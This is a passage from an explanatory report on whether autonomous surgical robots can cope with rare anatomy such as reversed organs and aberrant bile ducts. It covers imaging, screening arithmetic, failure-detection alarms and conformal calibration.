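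The study also raises doubts about how much ex vivo results reveal about living patients. Yee and colleagues had 533 earlier demonstrations from rabbit cadavers. They trained six policies, with and without pretraining on these demonstrations, using a quarter, half or all of the live-animal data. All six passed the same acceptance tests, which the team had fixed in advance. They conclude that ex vivo training "did not change a single in-vivo decision", but they compared the policies on recordings and ran only one on live animals.

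The cadaver data reduced prediction error by about 14 percent when live data was scarcest, but made almost no difference otherwise. The live operations also used a different cutting instrument, so the two sets of recordings differed in more than whether the animal was alive. Even so, developers can't assume that practice on removed organs will carry over to live surgery.

Accuracy on recordings is also not a safe substitute for running the robot. In the team's simulator, the policy with the lowest error on recordings was one of the least safe. Letting more of the image-processing network adapt during training reduced this error from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its port rose from 6 to 69 percent.

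Yee and colleagues don't report any unusual anatomy among their eight rabbits, but a rare variant would be unlikely to appear in so few animals. They also cite Long and colleagues (2025), who used policies trained in simulation for three assisting tasks in a live animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips.

In another live-animal study, surgeons at the University of California San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from pigs in July 2026. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two completed operations, with 56 minutes of active control in one and 32 in the other. The robots were teleoperated, as the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) makes clear. Because a person controlled the movements and judged the anatomy, the study tested the robots' physical manipulation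 but not their perception.

In published studies, no learned policy appears to have performed the clipping and cutting steps of a gallbladder removal in a live animal or operated on a person's abdomen.

### Robots already in hospitals

Surgeon-controlled robots, by contrast, must have been used on many patients with unusual anatomy. Yee and colleagues cite the manufacturer's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci operations worldwide in 2025. If people with situs inversus totalis have these operations as often as other people, between 315 and 630 of the patients had reversed organs. Many more would have had local variants, inflammation or scarring.

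In these operations the surgeon interprets the anatomy, so a good outcome in a patient with reversed organs is evidence about the surgeon and the instruments. It can't show that an autonomous robot would operate successfully on the same anatomy.

Injuries are similarly hard to interpret. Hospitals, manufacturers and patients can report harm involving a device to the FDA, but a report or a lawsuit is only an allegation that the device was at fault. Adding AI to a product may also lead people to report problems they would once have blamed on the surgeon or the disease. To establish that software misread unusual anatomy, an investigator would need to know what the software displayed, what the patient's anatomy was, and whether the surgeon acted on the display. Without the scans and the operative video, an injury caused by a misread variant can look the same as one caused by a misplaced instrument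 or an ordinary surgical error.

Little of the experience from hospitals reaches the developers of autonomous robots. Chen and colleagues say that regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from recording the arms' movements during clinical operations. Their method estimates the movements from video instead, so in principle developers could learn from the videos that surgeons publish of patients with reversed organs or aberrant ducts. However, the estimates are still coarse for work on such small structures.

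## Can unusual anatomy be found before the operation?

Doctors can usually find complete organ reversal before an operation because almost any image of the chest or abdomen shows it, but the image has to be the right way round and someone has to notice the reversal. Aberrant ducts and arteries are harder to find because they show up well only on scans that many gallbladder patients never have.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
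|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | Known reversal, earlier operations, affected relatives | Anything nobody has diagnosed |
| Examination and heart tracing (ECG) | A heart on the right | The layout of the abdomen, all ducts and vessels |
| Chest X-ray | Heart and stomach bubble on the unusual side | Ducts and vessels near the gallbladder |
| Ultrasound | Gallstones, the side of the liver and gallbladder | Much of the fine duct and vessel anatomy |
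| CT | The position of every organ and, with contrast dye, the vessels | Some aberrant arteries, bile ducts of normal width |
| MRI of the bile ducts | How the ducts join | Ducts blurred by movement or hidden by disease |

### What the patient can say

The easiest check is to ask the patient. Mohammed and Arif (2019), in *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy for left-sided gall bladder in situs inversus totalis patient*, describe a 28-year-old man who knew that his organs were reversed and had a nephew with the same condition. According to a Brazilian guideline on exercise testing, *Diretriz Brasileira de Ergometria em População Adulta* (2024), doctors usually diagnose a right-sided heart in childhood, and patients tend to mention it.

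*Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Patient with Right-Sided Heart* says instead that most people with a reversed heart and abdomen don't know until they need medical care. The answer may depend on age and country, since Yokoi and colleagues note that ultrasound before birth and other scans now find more cases early. But doctors still discover some cases late, so a patient who says they don't have reversed organs may not know. One man learned of his reversal at 45 (Bayisa, Baharu and colleagues, 2025, *Incidental Diagnosis of Situs Inversus Totalis in a 45‐Year‐Old Male*), and another at 59 (*Incidental Finding of Dextrocardia with Situs Inversus in a 59-Year-Old Man*).

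Earlier operations can provide clues. When Enciu and colleagues' patient was a child, a surgeon could not find the appendix, a hint of reversal that apparently nobody followed up. *Imaging findings in a case of situs inversus totalis* describes a woman who had her gallbladder removed many years before doctors documented her reversal. Her old records were missing, so it is unclear whether the surgeon knew. Old operation notes are also the best guide to missing or rerouted organs and to where scar tissue is likely. Bayisa and colleagues recommend telling patients about their mirrored anatomy, which would let them warn the next doctor.

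A doctor can detect a right-sided heart by touch, by listening or with an ECG. *The role of electrocardiogram in the diagnosis of dextrocardia* (Ogunlade, Ayoka and colleagues, 2015) reports the ECG pattern in a 22-year-old man who had come for a routine medical test. The main spikes in one limb lead pointed down instead of up, and the upward spikes shrank across the chest instead of growing, but neither finding shows which side the liver is on.

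### X-rays and ultrasound

In complete reversal, a chest X-ray shows the heart, and often the gas bubble in the stomach, on the opposite side from usual. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy in situs inversus totalis: Case report with review of techniques* (AlKhlaiwy, AlMuhsin and colleagues, 2019) describes a 40-year-old man who had pain in the middle and left of his upper abdomen for a month. He went to the emergency department repeatedly and received painkillers and antacids. A chest X-ray then showed his heart and stomach bubble on the right, and ultrasound found a gallstone on the left. *Acute Cholecystitis in a Patient With Situs Inversus Totalis* points out that doctors can easily mistake left-sided gallbladder pain for an inflamed stomach.

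Ultrasound is the standard test for gallstones, so nearly every gallbladder patient gets one. Enciu and colleagues' own patient had a gallbladder on the left, and the team ordered a CT scan partly to rule out the possibility that the liver was in its usual place. They consider CT and MRI more sensitive than ultrasound for local anatomy, but about half of the patients with reversed organs in their review apparently had neither scan before surgery.

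### Ducts and arteries

Magnetic resonance cholangiopancreatography (MRCP), an MRI scan adjusted to make the fluid in the bile ducts stand out, is the best way to image the ducts without surgery or injected dye. Jaganathan, Ray and Velaga (2023), in *Our Experience in Tracking the Tract*, compared it with X-ray cholangiograms taken during surgery in 65 people donating part of their liver. MRCP found all 29 duct variants that the cholangiograms showed, a sensitivity of 100 percent. It also appeared to show a variant in two of the 36 donors with standard ducts, a specificity of about 94 percent.

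These figures probably overstate how well the scan works, because the team excluded another 15 scans that breathing had blurred too much to interpret. With those included, MRCP gave a usable picture in 65 of 80 donors. The donors were healthy adults, usually scanned after an overnight fast.

Most of the variants also weren't the kind that matters most in gallbladder removal. In 16 donors, a duct from the back of the right side of the liver drained into the left hepatic duct, which mainly concerns surgeons dividing the liver. Only six donors had a variant lower down, where a gallbladder surgeon works. Five of them had a right-sided duct that joined the common hepatic duct or the main duct, and one had an unusual cystic duct. MRCP found all six, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could still be about 60 percent.

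The evidence on the cystic duct itself is weaker. *Anatomical Variations of Cystic Ducts in Magnetic Resonance Cholangiopancreatography and Clinical Implications* calls MRCP excellent, but the study had no cholangiograms to check the MRCP findings against. In some patients, nearby disease or overlapping structures made it impossible to assess the cystic duct.

Studies of natural variation also tend to leave out patients whose anatomy has been changed by disease or surgery. *Incidence and clinical significance of biliary and pancreatic duct variations* excluded anyone with earlier gallbladder, liver or pancreas surgery, and anyone with a mass that might distort the ducts. These exclusions make sense for counting congenital variants, but the results don't show how well MRCP works in such patients.

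CT with contrast dye is better for arteries. The review *Importance of Anatomical Variation of the Hepatic Artery* reports a sensitivity of 96.3 percent and specificity of 87 percent for detecting an aberrant right hepatic artery. Because scans sometimes miss these arteries, the review suggests feeling for a pulse before dissecting. This requires a hand in the abdomen, so a surgeon using keyhole instruments can't do it, nor can a robot guided only by a camera.

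For a patient with reversed organs, Mohammed and Arif would use MRCP to image the ducts and CT to image the vessels. This is practical when doctors already know about the reversal and have time to plan.

### When there is no time to scan

In an emergency, surgeons may not know that a patient's anatomy is unusual or have time to check. Aburayya and colleagues' patient, for example, had only an ultrasound scan before the operation that injured her bile duct. MRCP is also harder in patients who need urgent surgery, because someone in pain may not be able to lie still and breathe evenly.

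Staff can still ask about earlier operations, feel for the heartbeat, and look at any existing ECG or chest X-ray. These checks can catch most complete reversals, but a busy team can misread them. *A Mirror-Image Heartache* reports a false diagnosis of a heart attack or its warning signs in a patient with reversed organs. *Situs Inversus Totalis in the Critical Care Unit* warns that bedside ultrasound and ECGs may confuse intensive care staff.

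None of these quick checks shows how the bile ducts join, so developers of an autonomous robot would have to treat an emergency patient's ducts as unknown, even when every organ is on the expected side.

### How a program could check a scan

A program could look for unusual anatomy in scans that patients have already had, including those taken for other reasons. It would work roughly like this:

1. Outline the liver, spleen, stomach, heart and other large organs.
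2. Find the centre of each organ and work out which side of the spine it is on.
3. Compare the sides with the usual pattern. If all are opposite, the patient may have complete reversal, and if only some are, partial reversal.
4. Trace the ducts and vessels, and compare their number and connections with the usual ones.
5. Send any mismatch to a radiologist, with the outlines, so that the reason for the alarm is visible.

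Checking several organs matters because the position of just one can be misleading. The Brazilian guideline distinguishes a reversed heart from one that has shifted to the right, for instance after removal of a lung or because a large collection of fluid on the left is pushing it. If the heart has only shifted, the liver and stomach would still be in their usual places.

The closest working examples come from scans of unborn babies. *Machine learning-based method for the detection of dextrocardia in ultrasound video clips* (Hernandez-Cruz, Patey and colleagues at Oxford, 2025) describes a system that outlines the chest, spine, stomach and heart, rejects uninformative frames, and determines which side of the chest the stomach and heart are on. The team trained it on 142 pairs of images and tested it on 14 videos, half of them showing a right-sided heart. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on a frame-by-frame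 measure. This is promising, but the seven videos without a right-sided heart are too few to show how often the system would raise a false alarm in routine use.

The same group's earlier paper, *Detection of fetal congenital heart defects on three-vessel view ultrasound videos* (2024), describes a program that checks whether three large vessels near the heart appear in the right order and with the expected relative sizes. It flags any video that breaks this pattern. The team reports a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 1.0 on 100 videos. However, a person had to outline the vessels in the first frame of each video, and the team had chosen videos in which the vessels were clearly visible.

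An equivalent for reversed organs on adult chest X-rays, if one has been published, is hard to find. A CT version could be built with existing software, since *TotalSegmentator* already outlines the liver, spleen, stomach and heart. But no published study appears to have tested such software on patients with reversed organs. This gap is serious because a program that has learned where the liver belongs might outline the wrong organ there, and the comparison would then miss the reversal. The program might instead find no liver at all, which would at least be a reason to raise an alarm.

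Checking connections, such as those between bile ducts, is further off. TotalSegmentator outlines 104 structures, but no bile ducts, and *Bile Duct Segmentation Methods Under 3D Slicer Applied to ERCP* (2023) says that researchers had published very few studies on outlining them. The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* found 15 studies that used AI to outline livers, ducts or vessels for planning transplants. Twelve used data from a single centre, and only one tested its model on outside data. There doesn't seem to be a published tool that classifies bile duct variants.

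*Advances in Artificial Intelligence‐Based Liver‐Related Semantic Segmentation Techniques and Applications* describes a network that Kazami and colleagues trained on CT scans of 110 healthy donors to map the liver's veins. One part of the network marks the vessels, another finds their centre lines, and a third links the centre points into a branching tree. The network misidentified between 0 and 4.4 percent of portal vein branches, depending on how far down the tree they were. A program could look for unusual anatomy by comparing such a tree with the usual branching pattern, though bile ducts are thinner and harder to see than portal veins.

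A program would also need a definition of "usual" for ducts. In *A New Quantitative Classification of the Extrahepatic Biliary Tract*, Renzulli, Brocchi and colleagues (2020) used MRCP scans of a large group of people to classify cystic duct anatomy by measurement. With data like these, a program could flag an unusually high or low junction.

### Reversed patient or reversed picture?

A flipped X-ray of an ordinary patient looks like an X-ray of someone with reversed organs. Flipping can also hide a real reversal. *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient* says that doctors commonly read X-rays of reversed patients as normal because they view the film the wrong way round. They see the heart on the unexpected side, assume the film is backwards, and turn it over.

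To prevent this, radiographers place a lead letter, L or R, beside the patient before taking the picture. Digital images also carry metadata, a record stored with the file that can include the side. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019) checked both in 4,619 X-ray examinations of arms and legs. The metadata lacked the side in 15 percent of examinations and contradicted the lead letter in 23 examinations, about 1 in 200 of the total.

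An error rate of 1 in 200 is 50 times the rate of complete reversal, which is 1 in 10,000. If chest images had wrong side information that often, nearly all apparent reversals would be clerical errors. The true rate for chest images may be much lower, because a heart on the unexpected side makes a mistake easy to notice, while a left hand looks much like a flipped right hand.

Filice and Frantz trained models to read the lead letters. Two of the models combined identified the correct side in 99 of 100 new examinations and left one undecided. A hospital could use such a model to catch contradictions before anyone reads the image, though a radiographer's initials on the marker can interfere with its reading. The letter may also be on the wrong side, and a backwards letter doesn't prove that the image is flipped, because radiographers sometimes put the marker down the wrong way round.

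CT and MRI offer an extra check for telling reversed organs from errors in recording the patient's position. If staff record that a patient lay face up when they were face down, the software swaps front and back as well as left and right, so the spine appears at the front. Confusing head-first with feet-first swaps top and bottom as well as left and right. In a patient with reversed organs, only left and right are swapped. But a program that mirrors a file while converting it also swaps only left and right, so the anatomy alone can't be used to tell the altered file from a scan of a patient with reversed organs.

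Software that automatically corrects a scan's orientation could hide reversed organs. *Recognition of Cardiac MRI Orientation via Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a network that sorts heart images into eight possible orientations, four of them mirror images, because the recorded orientation can be wrong. In *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs*, Panaccione, Lomurno and Matteucci (2026) use the positions of the heart, spine, lungs and liver to work out how each of several CT-generating models orients its images, then flip the images to match real scans. This is sensible for artificial scans, but if a hospital did the same to each patient's scan, every patient with reversed organs would appear to have ordinary anatomy before a screening program could flag them. The screening therefore has to run on the original file.

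When an image is in doubt, it has to be checked against a source that the same mistake couldn't have affected, such as an ECG, a fresh ultrasound, an older scan from another hospital or a hand on the patient's chest. A second image made from the same file doesn't help. An ECG can also mislead, because swapping the arm electrodes inverts the same limb lead that a reversed heart does. But the swap leaves the chest leads looking normal, so the whole tracing can usually distinguish the two.

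### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate test raises mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 has complete reversal and that a program has 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity. Among a million patients, 100 have reversed organs, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. The chance that an alarm is right is then

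99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1 percent

Raising the specificity makes a large difference:

| Specificity | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

A specificity of 99.99 percent is hard even to demonstrate, because developers would need about 30,000 scans of ordinary anatomy without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident of it.

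Two tests in a row can achieve the same thing more easily. If a second test also has 99 percent specificity and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, only 1 in 10,000 ordinary patients will trigger both alarms, and about half of all double alarms will be correct. The calculation fails if both tests rely on the same flipped file, because their errors are then related.

Fetal heart screening has a milder version of the problem. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help detect congenital heart disease on fetal ultrasound?* reports on a model with 95 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity in 4,108 examinations, 0.9 percent of which showed heart disease. At those rates, about 18 percent of its alarms would have been right. The problem is smaller for variants that are more common than reversal. If 1 patient in 10 had an aberrant right hepatic artery, nearly half of the CT alarms would be right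 at the sensitivity and specificity given earlier.

Whether a 1 percent hit rate is acceptable depends on what staff must do after each alarm. In a hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year, the program with 99 percent specificity would raise about five false alarms a year and find one reversed patient in roughly 20 years. If a radiologist only has to look at the scan again after each alarm, the extra work would take a few minutes a year. A fetal screening service already works this way. Its software analyses clips during the examination so that staff can take a second look before the patient leaves. It detected all four severe heart defects in 1,253 scans, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026).

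If the same hospital cancelled the operation after every alarm, it would turn away about 100 patients with ordinary anatomy for each one with reversed organs. Some would have another attack of pain or inflammation while they waited. Cancelling might not help the patient with reversed organs either, since surgeons can operate safely on a mirrored abdomen if they have prepared for it. Staff who saw 100 false alarms in a row might also start to ignore alarms, including the real one.

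A negative result from such a program adds little reassurance, because the chance that the patient had reversed organs was only 1 in 10,000 before the scan. A program that compares only the sides of large organs will also miss an aberrant bile duct, however accurate it is.

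## Can the system notice unusual anatomy during the operation?

An alarm that monitors the camera image could detect some unusual anatomy during surgery, but researchers have mostly built such alarms to catch other problems, such as a dropped needle, a lost grip or a blurred picture. No published study appears to have tested one on a reversed abdomen or an aberrant duct, though how each alarm works gives some idea of what it would miss.

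Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The term covers both blood smeared on the camera lens, which changes how everything looks but not the correct labels, and an extra bile duct, which may have no correct label on the model's list. Inputs that closely resemble the training data are the hardest to detect, and an extra duct has the same colour and texture as an ordinary one and nearly the same position.

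| What the alarm measures | How it could miss unusual anatomy |
|---|---|
| Confidence: how clearly one label or movement beats the others | An aberrant duct can look like a perfectly good cystic duct |
| Disagreement: how far several models differ | All of them learned from ordinary patients |
| Distance: how far the image lies from the training images | Close up, reversed tissue looks much like any other tissue |
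| Deviation: whether the scene changes as usual after a movement | The wrong duct moves and flattens under a clip much as the right one does |

### Confidence and distance

A model can assign high confidence to a structure that fits none of its labels well, because softmax only compares the labels with each other. According to *CORE* (2026), every warning method that relies only on the model's outputs can miss such cases. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports an example from images of retinal blood vessels. The model assigned appropriately low confidence to blurred edges and very thin vessels, but it sometimes labelled bright reflections as vessels with high confidence. Neither of the two uncertainty measures tested caught these errors reliably.

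An alarm can also use the network's features, the long list of numbers it computes to describe an image, instead of its outputs. The software measures how far these features lie from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how this can fail. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. They scored the alarm by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. The distance alarm scored 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

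Something similar could happen with bile ducts. The ATLAS model learned a single "bile duct" class, so it wasn't trained to tell a cystic duct from a main duct. Its features for an aberrant duct might therefore be almost the same as for an ordinary one, though nobody has checked.

Li and colleagues could improve distance alarms by more than 10 percentage points on average by using only the most informative features. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made the alarm worse at detecting others, so a developer would have to know in advance which variants to look for. They argue that larger models and added training on unfamiliar examples don't solve the underlying problem, though they accept that these alarms sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. The results are a reason for caution about surgical video, but the experiments used everyday photographs and didn't test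 it directly.

A fully reversed abdomen should be easier to detect from a distance score, at least in a wide view that shows several organs. But if the developers flipped training images at random, the training data included mirrored views, so a reversed abdomen might not trigger the alarm. The same flipping could make the network better at labelling reversed organs.

### Disagreement among several models

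Developers can also train several models and measure how much their answers differ. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) did this for organ outlines on 247 CT scans, using networks trained on different portions of the data. Disagreement separated poor outlines from good ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. When the software doesn't predict a structure at all, however, there is no outline in which to measure uncertainty. This happened for only about 50 of 17,740 structures, but an aberrant duct would be missed in the same way if every network labeled it as background.

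Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested disagreement between models as a way to detect failure on a da Vinci research robot. They trained five copies of a model in simulation to pull a soft box into a target shape, then had the robot do the same with chicken and beef. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled the training, but in only one of 15 harder trials, which involved unfamiliar tissue shapes, poor grasp points or targets that needed several movements.

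How disagreement changed over the robot's first steps predicted failure well, while the amount of disagreement predicted it poorly. Of 40 trials with the alarm, 21 needed human help. An alarm based on disagreement about position went off in 19 of these and in four of the 19 trials that needed no help. The team reports that success rose from 47.5 to 95 percent, but the higher figure includes trials that a person finished.

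Disagreement among the models can therefore reveal tissue of an unfamiliar shape, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake they have all learned. The five copies differed only in their random starting values. If the cystic duct had been on the left in every training example, all five might select the left tube even in a patient whose duct is on the right. Li and colleagues make the same general objection to groups of models.

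Disagreement can also be harmless. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, two very different movements are both correct. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by measuring whether the proposed movements fall into a few clear groups or scatter. The alarm goes off only if the movements scatter and the camera view is also unfamiliar. This prevents many false alarms when a robot can cope with a new scene, but the alarm would also stay off in an unfamiliar abdomen if the proposed movements consistently led towards the wrong duct.

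### Does the scene change as it should?

FoMo-FD, described by Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, checks whether the scene responds normally to the robot's movements. It works in four steps:

1. An image network converts each frame of successful demonstrations into a compact numerical description.
2. A second network learns what normally happens next. It takes the descriptions of four recent frames and the next four commanded movements, and learns to turn random noise into a description that could plausibly follow.
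3. During the operation, the software runs this process backwards, starting from the frame that the camera actually recorded. A normal frame leads back to a point near the centre of the noise distribution, and a strange one to a point far away. The score is the squared distance from the centre, divided by the variance of the noise.
4. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold set from successful runs of the robot.

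On the real robot, the frames and movements behind each score cover less than a second.

To set the threshold, the team recorded N successful runs and noted the highest score in each. With these peaks sorted from lowest to highest, s₍₁₎ to s₍N₎, and a target false alarm rate α, the threshold is

λ = s₍k₎, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 19 runs and α = 0.05, k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs. With this formula, a 5 percent target requires at least 19 runs.

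The tests covered four tasks and twenty kinds of failure, some natural and some induced by the team. The results below are for the main model with a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Task | Kinds of failure | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a needle (simulated) | Dropped, slipping or badly held needle; blood on the view; odd starting position; movements that don't match commands | 118 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
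| Placing a ring over a post (simulated) | Dropped, slipping or badly held ring; blood on the view; misalignment; sideways drift | 112 of 120 | 2 of 20 |
| Pulling tissue aside (real robot) | Lost grip; tissue held fast; disturbed tissue; stray needle | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Inserting a shunt, a small tube (real robot) | Misalignment; disturbed shunt; sideways drift; frozen camera | 37 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

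Overall, FoMo-FD detected 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. When the model was trained four times from different random starting values, the averages were 93.4 and 4.7 percent, so the main model did slightly better than a typical one. An alarm adapted from Thompson and colleagues' method detected 32.2 percent of the same failures at the same 2.5 percent false alarm rate.

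Detection fell to 46.2 percent with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace. This is a problem for keyhole surgery, because the wrist cameras on robots such as SRT-H are too bulky for the ports.

When FoMo-FD detected a failure, it raised the alarm an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It detected blood on the view in less than a tenth of a second, but took 3.4 seconds to detect an odd starting position for the needle. A one-second delay may be acceptable when tissue is slipping from a grasper, but a clip or a pair of scissors could close in that time.

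The twenty failures did not include anatomical variants. The closest substitutes were tissue fixed in place, which is somewhat like scarring, and a stray needle, which is an unexpected object. The wrist-camera alarm caught both in all ten runs. This is encouraging for scarred abdomens, though the tissue was synthetic.

A misidentified duct would probably be harder to detect. If a robot closed a clip on the main bile duct, the clip would approach, the tube would flatten and the jaws would open again, just as in a successful run. The score could stay low throughout because only the choice of duct would be wrong. This is an inference from the design, but Huang and colleagues mention a related weakness. FoMo-FD scores each frame in light of the ones before it, so its score may be less sensitive when those earlier frames were already abnormal, as they would be if an aberrant duct had been in view.

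One suggestion is to add an alarm that judges each moment by itself. With the fixed camera, this raised detection from 46.2 to 64.1 percent, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

FoMo-FD's threshold is an example of conformal calibration. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the 19 calibration runs, meaning that only chance determines which of the 20 comes last, then each run has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest peak. The new run can set off the alarm only if its peak is the highest, so the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. This bound holds however the scores are distributed.

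This guarantee limits false alarms in runs like the calibration runs, but it doesn't ensure that the alarm catches failures, since an alarm that never went off would also satisfy it. The 95.6 percent detection rate was measured on twenty particular failures and can't be assumed to hold for a rare anatomy.

Even the limit on false alarms may not hold for an unusual patient. If every calibration run involved ordinary anatomy, the alarm could go off repeatedly while the robot was operating successfully on a reversed abdomen.

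Developers can use the same mathematics to limit misses, but again only on average. Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026), in *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, adjust organ outlines so that, on average across patients, they leave out at most a chosen share of the organ. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and 1 patient in 10,000 has reversed organs. An outlining program could miss the organ completely in every reversed patient and still meet the limit, because those misses would raise the average by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

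A method can also meet such a target by enlarging its outlines. When Gaillochet and colleagues set a 5 percent limit for the right ventricle of the heart, the standard method stretched the outline about twentyfold, and its Dice score fell to 0.11. Their own method stretched it about threefold and scored 0.50. An outline that covers most of the image doesn't help a surgeon decide where to put a clip, even though it will rarely miss a duct.

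Combining several guarantees weakens them. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted how instruments would move in pituitary surgery. They built one set of ranges that should contain the true direction 70 percent of the time, and another set for the distance. Each set came close to its target, but the direction and distance were both within range only 44 percent of the time until the team widened the ranges. Similarly, a robot with two alarms, each limited to false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, could raise a false alarm in up to 10 percent of them. The study also had only ten patients for calibration and testing together, far too few to include much unusual anatomy.

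### A check that usually abstains

In their November 2026 study of the critical view of safety, Xiang and colleagues try to address the weakness of averages with a stricter rule. The rule is meant to avoid wrongly confirming the disputed videos described earlier, which only one of three experts had accepted.

An ordinary threshold allows the model to confirm 10 percent of all inadequate videos. These errors are concentrated among videos that some experts also accept, because the model gives its highest scores to the inadequate videos that look most nearly adequate. Xiang and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions about how expert panels vote, a more accurate model makes this concentration worse. Their 11 development models showed the same tendency, but the result was also compatible with no relationship. The ordinary threshold wrongly confirmed eight disputed videos, five of which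 failed the two-structures condition, the one most relevant to extra ducts and arteries.

The stricter rule has to respect the 10 percent limit in several groups separately. These are all inadequate videos, the disputed ones, and the inadequate videos from each large camera-vendor and country group. A further limit applies to confirmations given before the critical view has appeared. For a possible threshold τ, and a group g with n calibration videos of which the model wrongly confirms N, the team calculates

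p(τ) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ N)

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of errors that would occur by chance in n videos if the true error rate were α. A small p means the group has too few errors for a true rate of α to be plausible. The rule takes the most permissive threshold for which p is at most δ in every group. With α and δ both set to 0.1, the calibration has at least a 90 percent chance of producing a threshold whose true error rate is 10 percent or less in every group.

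The team fixed the code, models and thresholds before downloading the test labels, then ran the test once. Of 300 videos, the stricter rule confirmed the critical view in 15 and abstained in 285, prompting the surgeon to keep checking. The ordinary threshold confirmed it in 54. Most of the abstentions were right, since the expert panels had judged only 62 of the videos adequate.

Seven of the 15 confirmations (47 percent) were wrong. This doesn't break the limit, because the rule controls the share of inadequate videos that it confirms (7 of 238, or 3 percent), not the share of confirmations that are wrong. A surgeon who sees a confirmation will care more about the 47 percent. Xiang and colleagues therefore describe a confirmation as advice that should not authorise clipping.

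The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the tested system, because adequate videos made up 29 percent of the training set but 21 percent of the test set, and videos from one hospital are not independent of each other. The stricter rule wrongly confirmed two of the 39 disputed videos, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 15 percent. The results were more reassuring when the team left each vendor and country out of calibration in turn. The stricter rule wrongly confirmed about 5 percent of the disputed videos in the omitted groups, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary threshold.

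In principle, developers could protect patients with unusual anatomy in the same way. They would need to know who these patients are only during calibration, so the method would work even if the system couldn't recognise a variant in the operating room. But a group needs enough patients. Even if the model makes no errors in the group, the calibration can succeed only when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

This requires 22 videos for a 10 percent limit and 230 for a 1 percent limit. If any protected group is smaller, the rule never confirms the critical view for anyone. If 1 patient in 10,000 has reversed organs, developers would have to collect videos of about 220,000 operations to expect 22 such patients. For a variant found in 1 patient in 100, they would need about 2,200. The true numbers are higher, because only inadequate videos count towards the 22. This guarantee is therefore realistic for the more common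 duct and artery variants, if surgeons label them, but hardly realistic for situs inversus totalis.

### Bad pictures and unusual patients

Smoke, blur and poor lighting can also make a model fail while its confidence stays high. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) describes a monitor for such failures. For each video frame, the monitor takes 22 measurements of the model's confidence, the shape of the outline that a segmentation model has drawn, the outline's steadiness from frame to frame, and the image quality. A classifier then uses these measurements to estimate the risk that the outline is wrong.

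The team tested the monitor on outlines of surgical instruments, not organs, after artificially degrading the video in six ways, such as motion blur, noise and heavy compression. When they tested it on one type of degradation left out of training, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for entropy. On degraded frames alone, it separated wrong outlines from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.95, so it was doing more than detecting poor image quality.

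The monitor would still be hard to use in an operating room. At a medium level of degradation, it raised false alarms on 40 percent of the correctly outlined frames. A single threshold missed 10 percent of failures overall, but half of those in the most mildly degraded frames. Setting a separate threshold for each level evened out the misses but raised the false alarm rate at the mildest level from 13 to 59 percent. The test frames came from only three operations. With a different segmentation model, SAM2, entropy, a measure of the model's confidence, detected failures better than the monitor did, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.90 at the lower of two quality thresholds.

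This monitor would probably be of little help with unusual anatomy. A sharp, well-lit view of an aberrant duct gives normal image-quality readings, and a wrong outline can be smooth and steady. The shape measurements might change in response to an extra piece of duct, but only if the segmentation model outlined it.

Separate warnings for the two problems are useful because a single warning light would not show which problem had triggered it. A surgeon can wipe the lens, clear the smoke and look again, and an alarm caused by the picture should then stop. If it continues on a clean picture, the patient's anatomy becomes a more likely explanation.

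### Checking against a scan or an X-ray

All the alarms described so far depend on the same camera image as the model they are meant to check. A safer approach is to compare the camera view with evidence from another source, whose errors have different causes.

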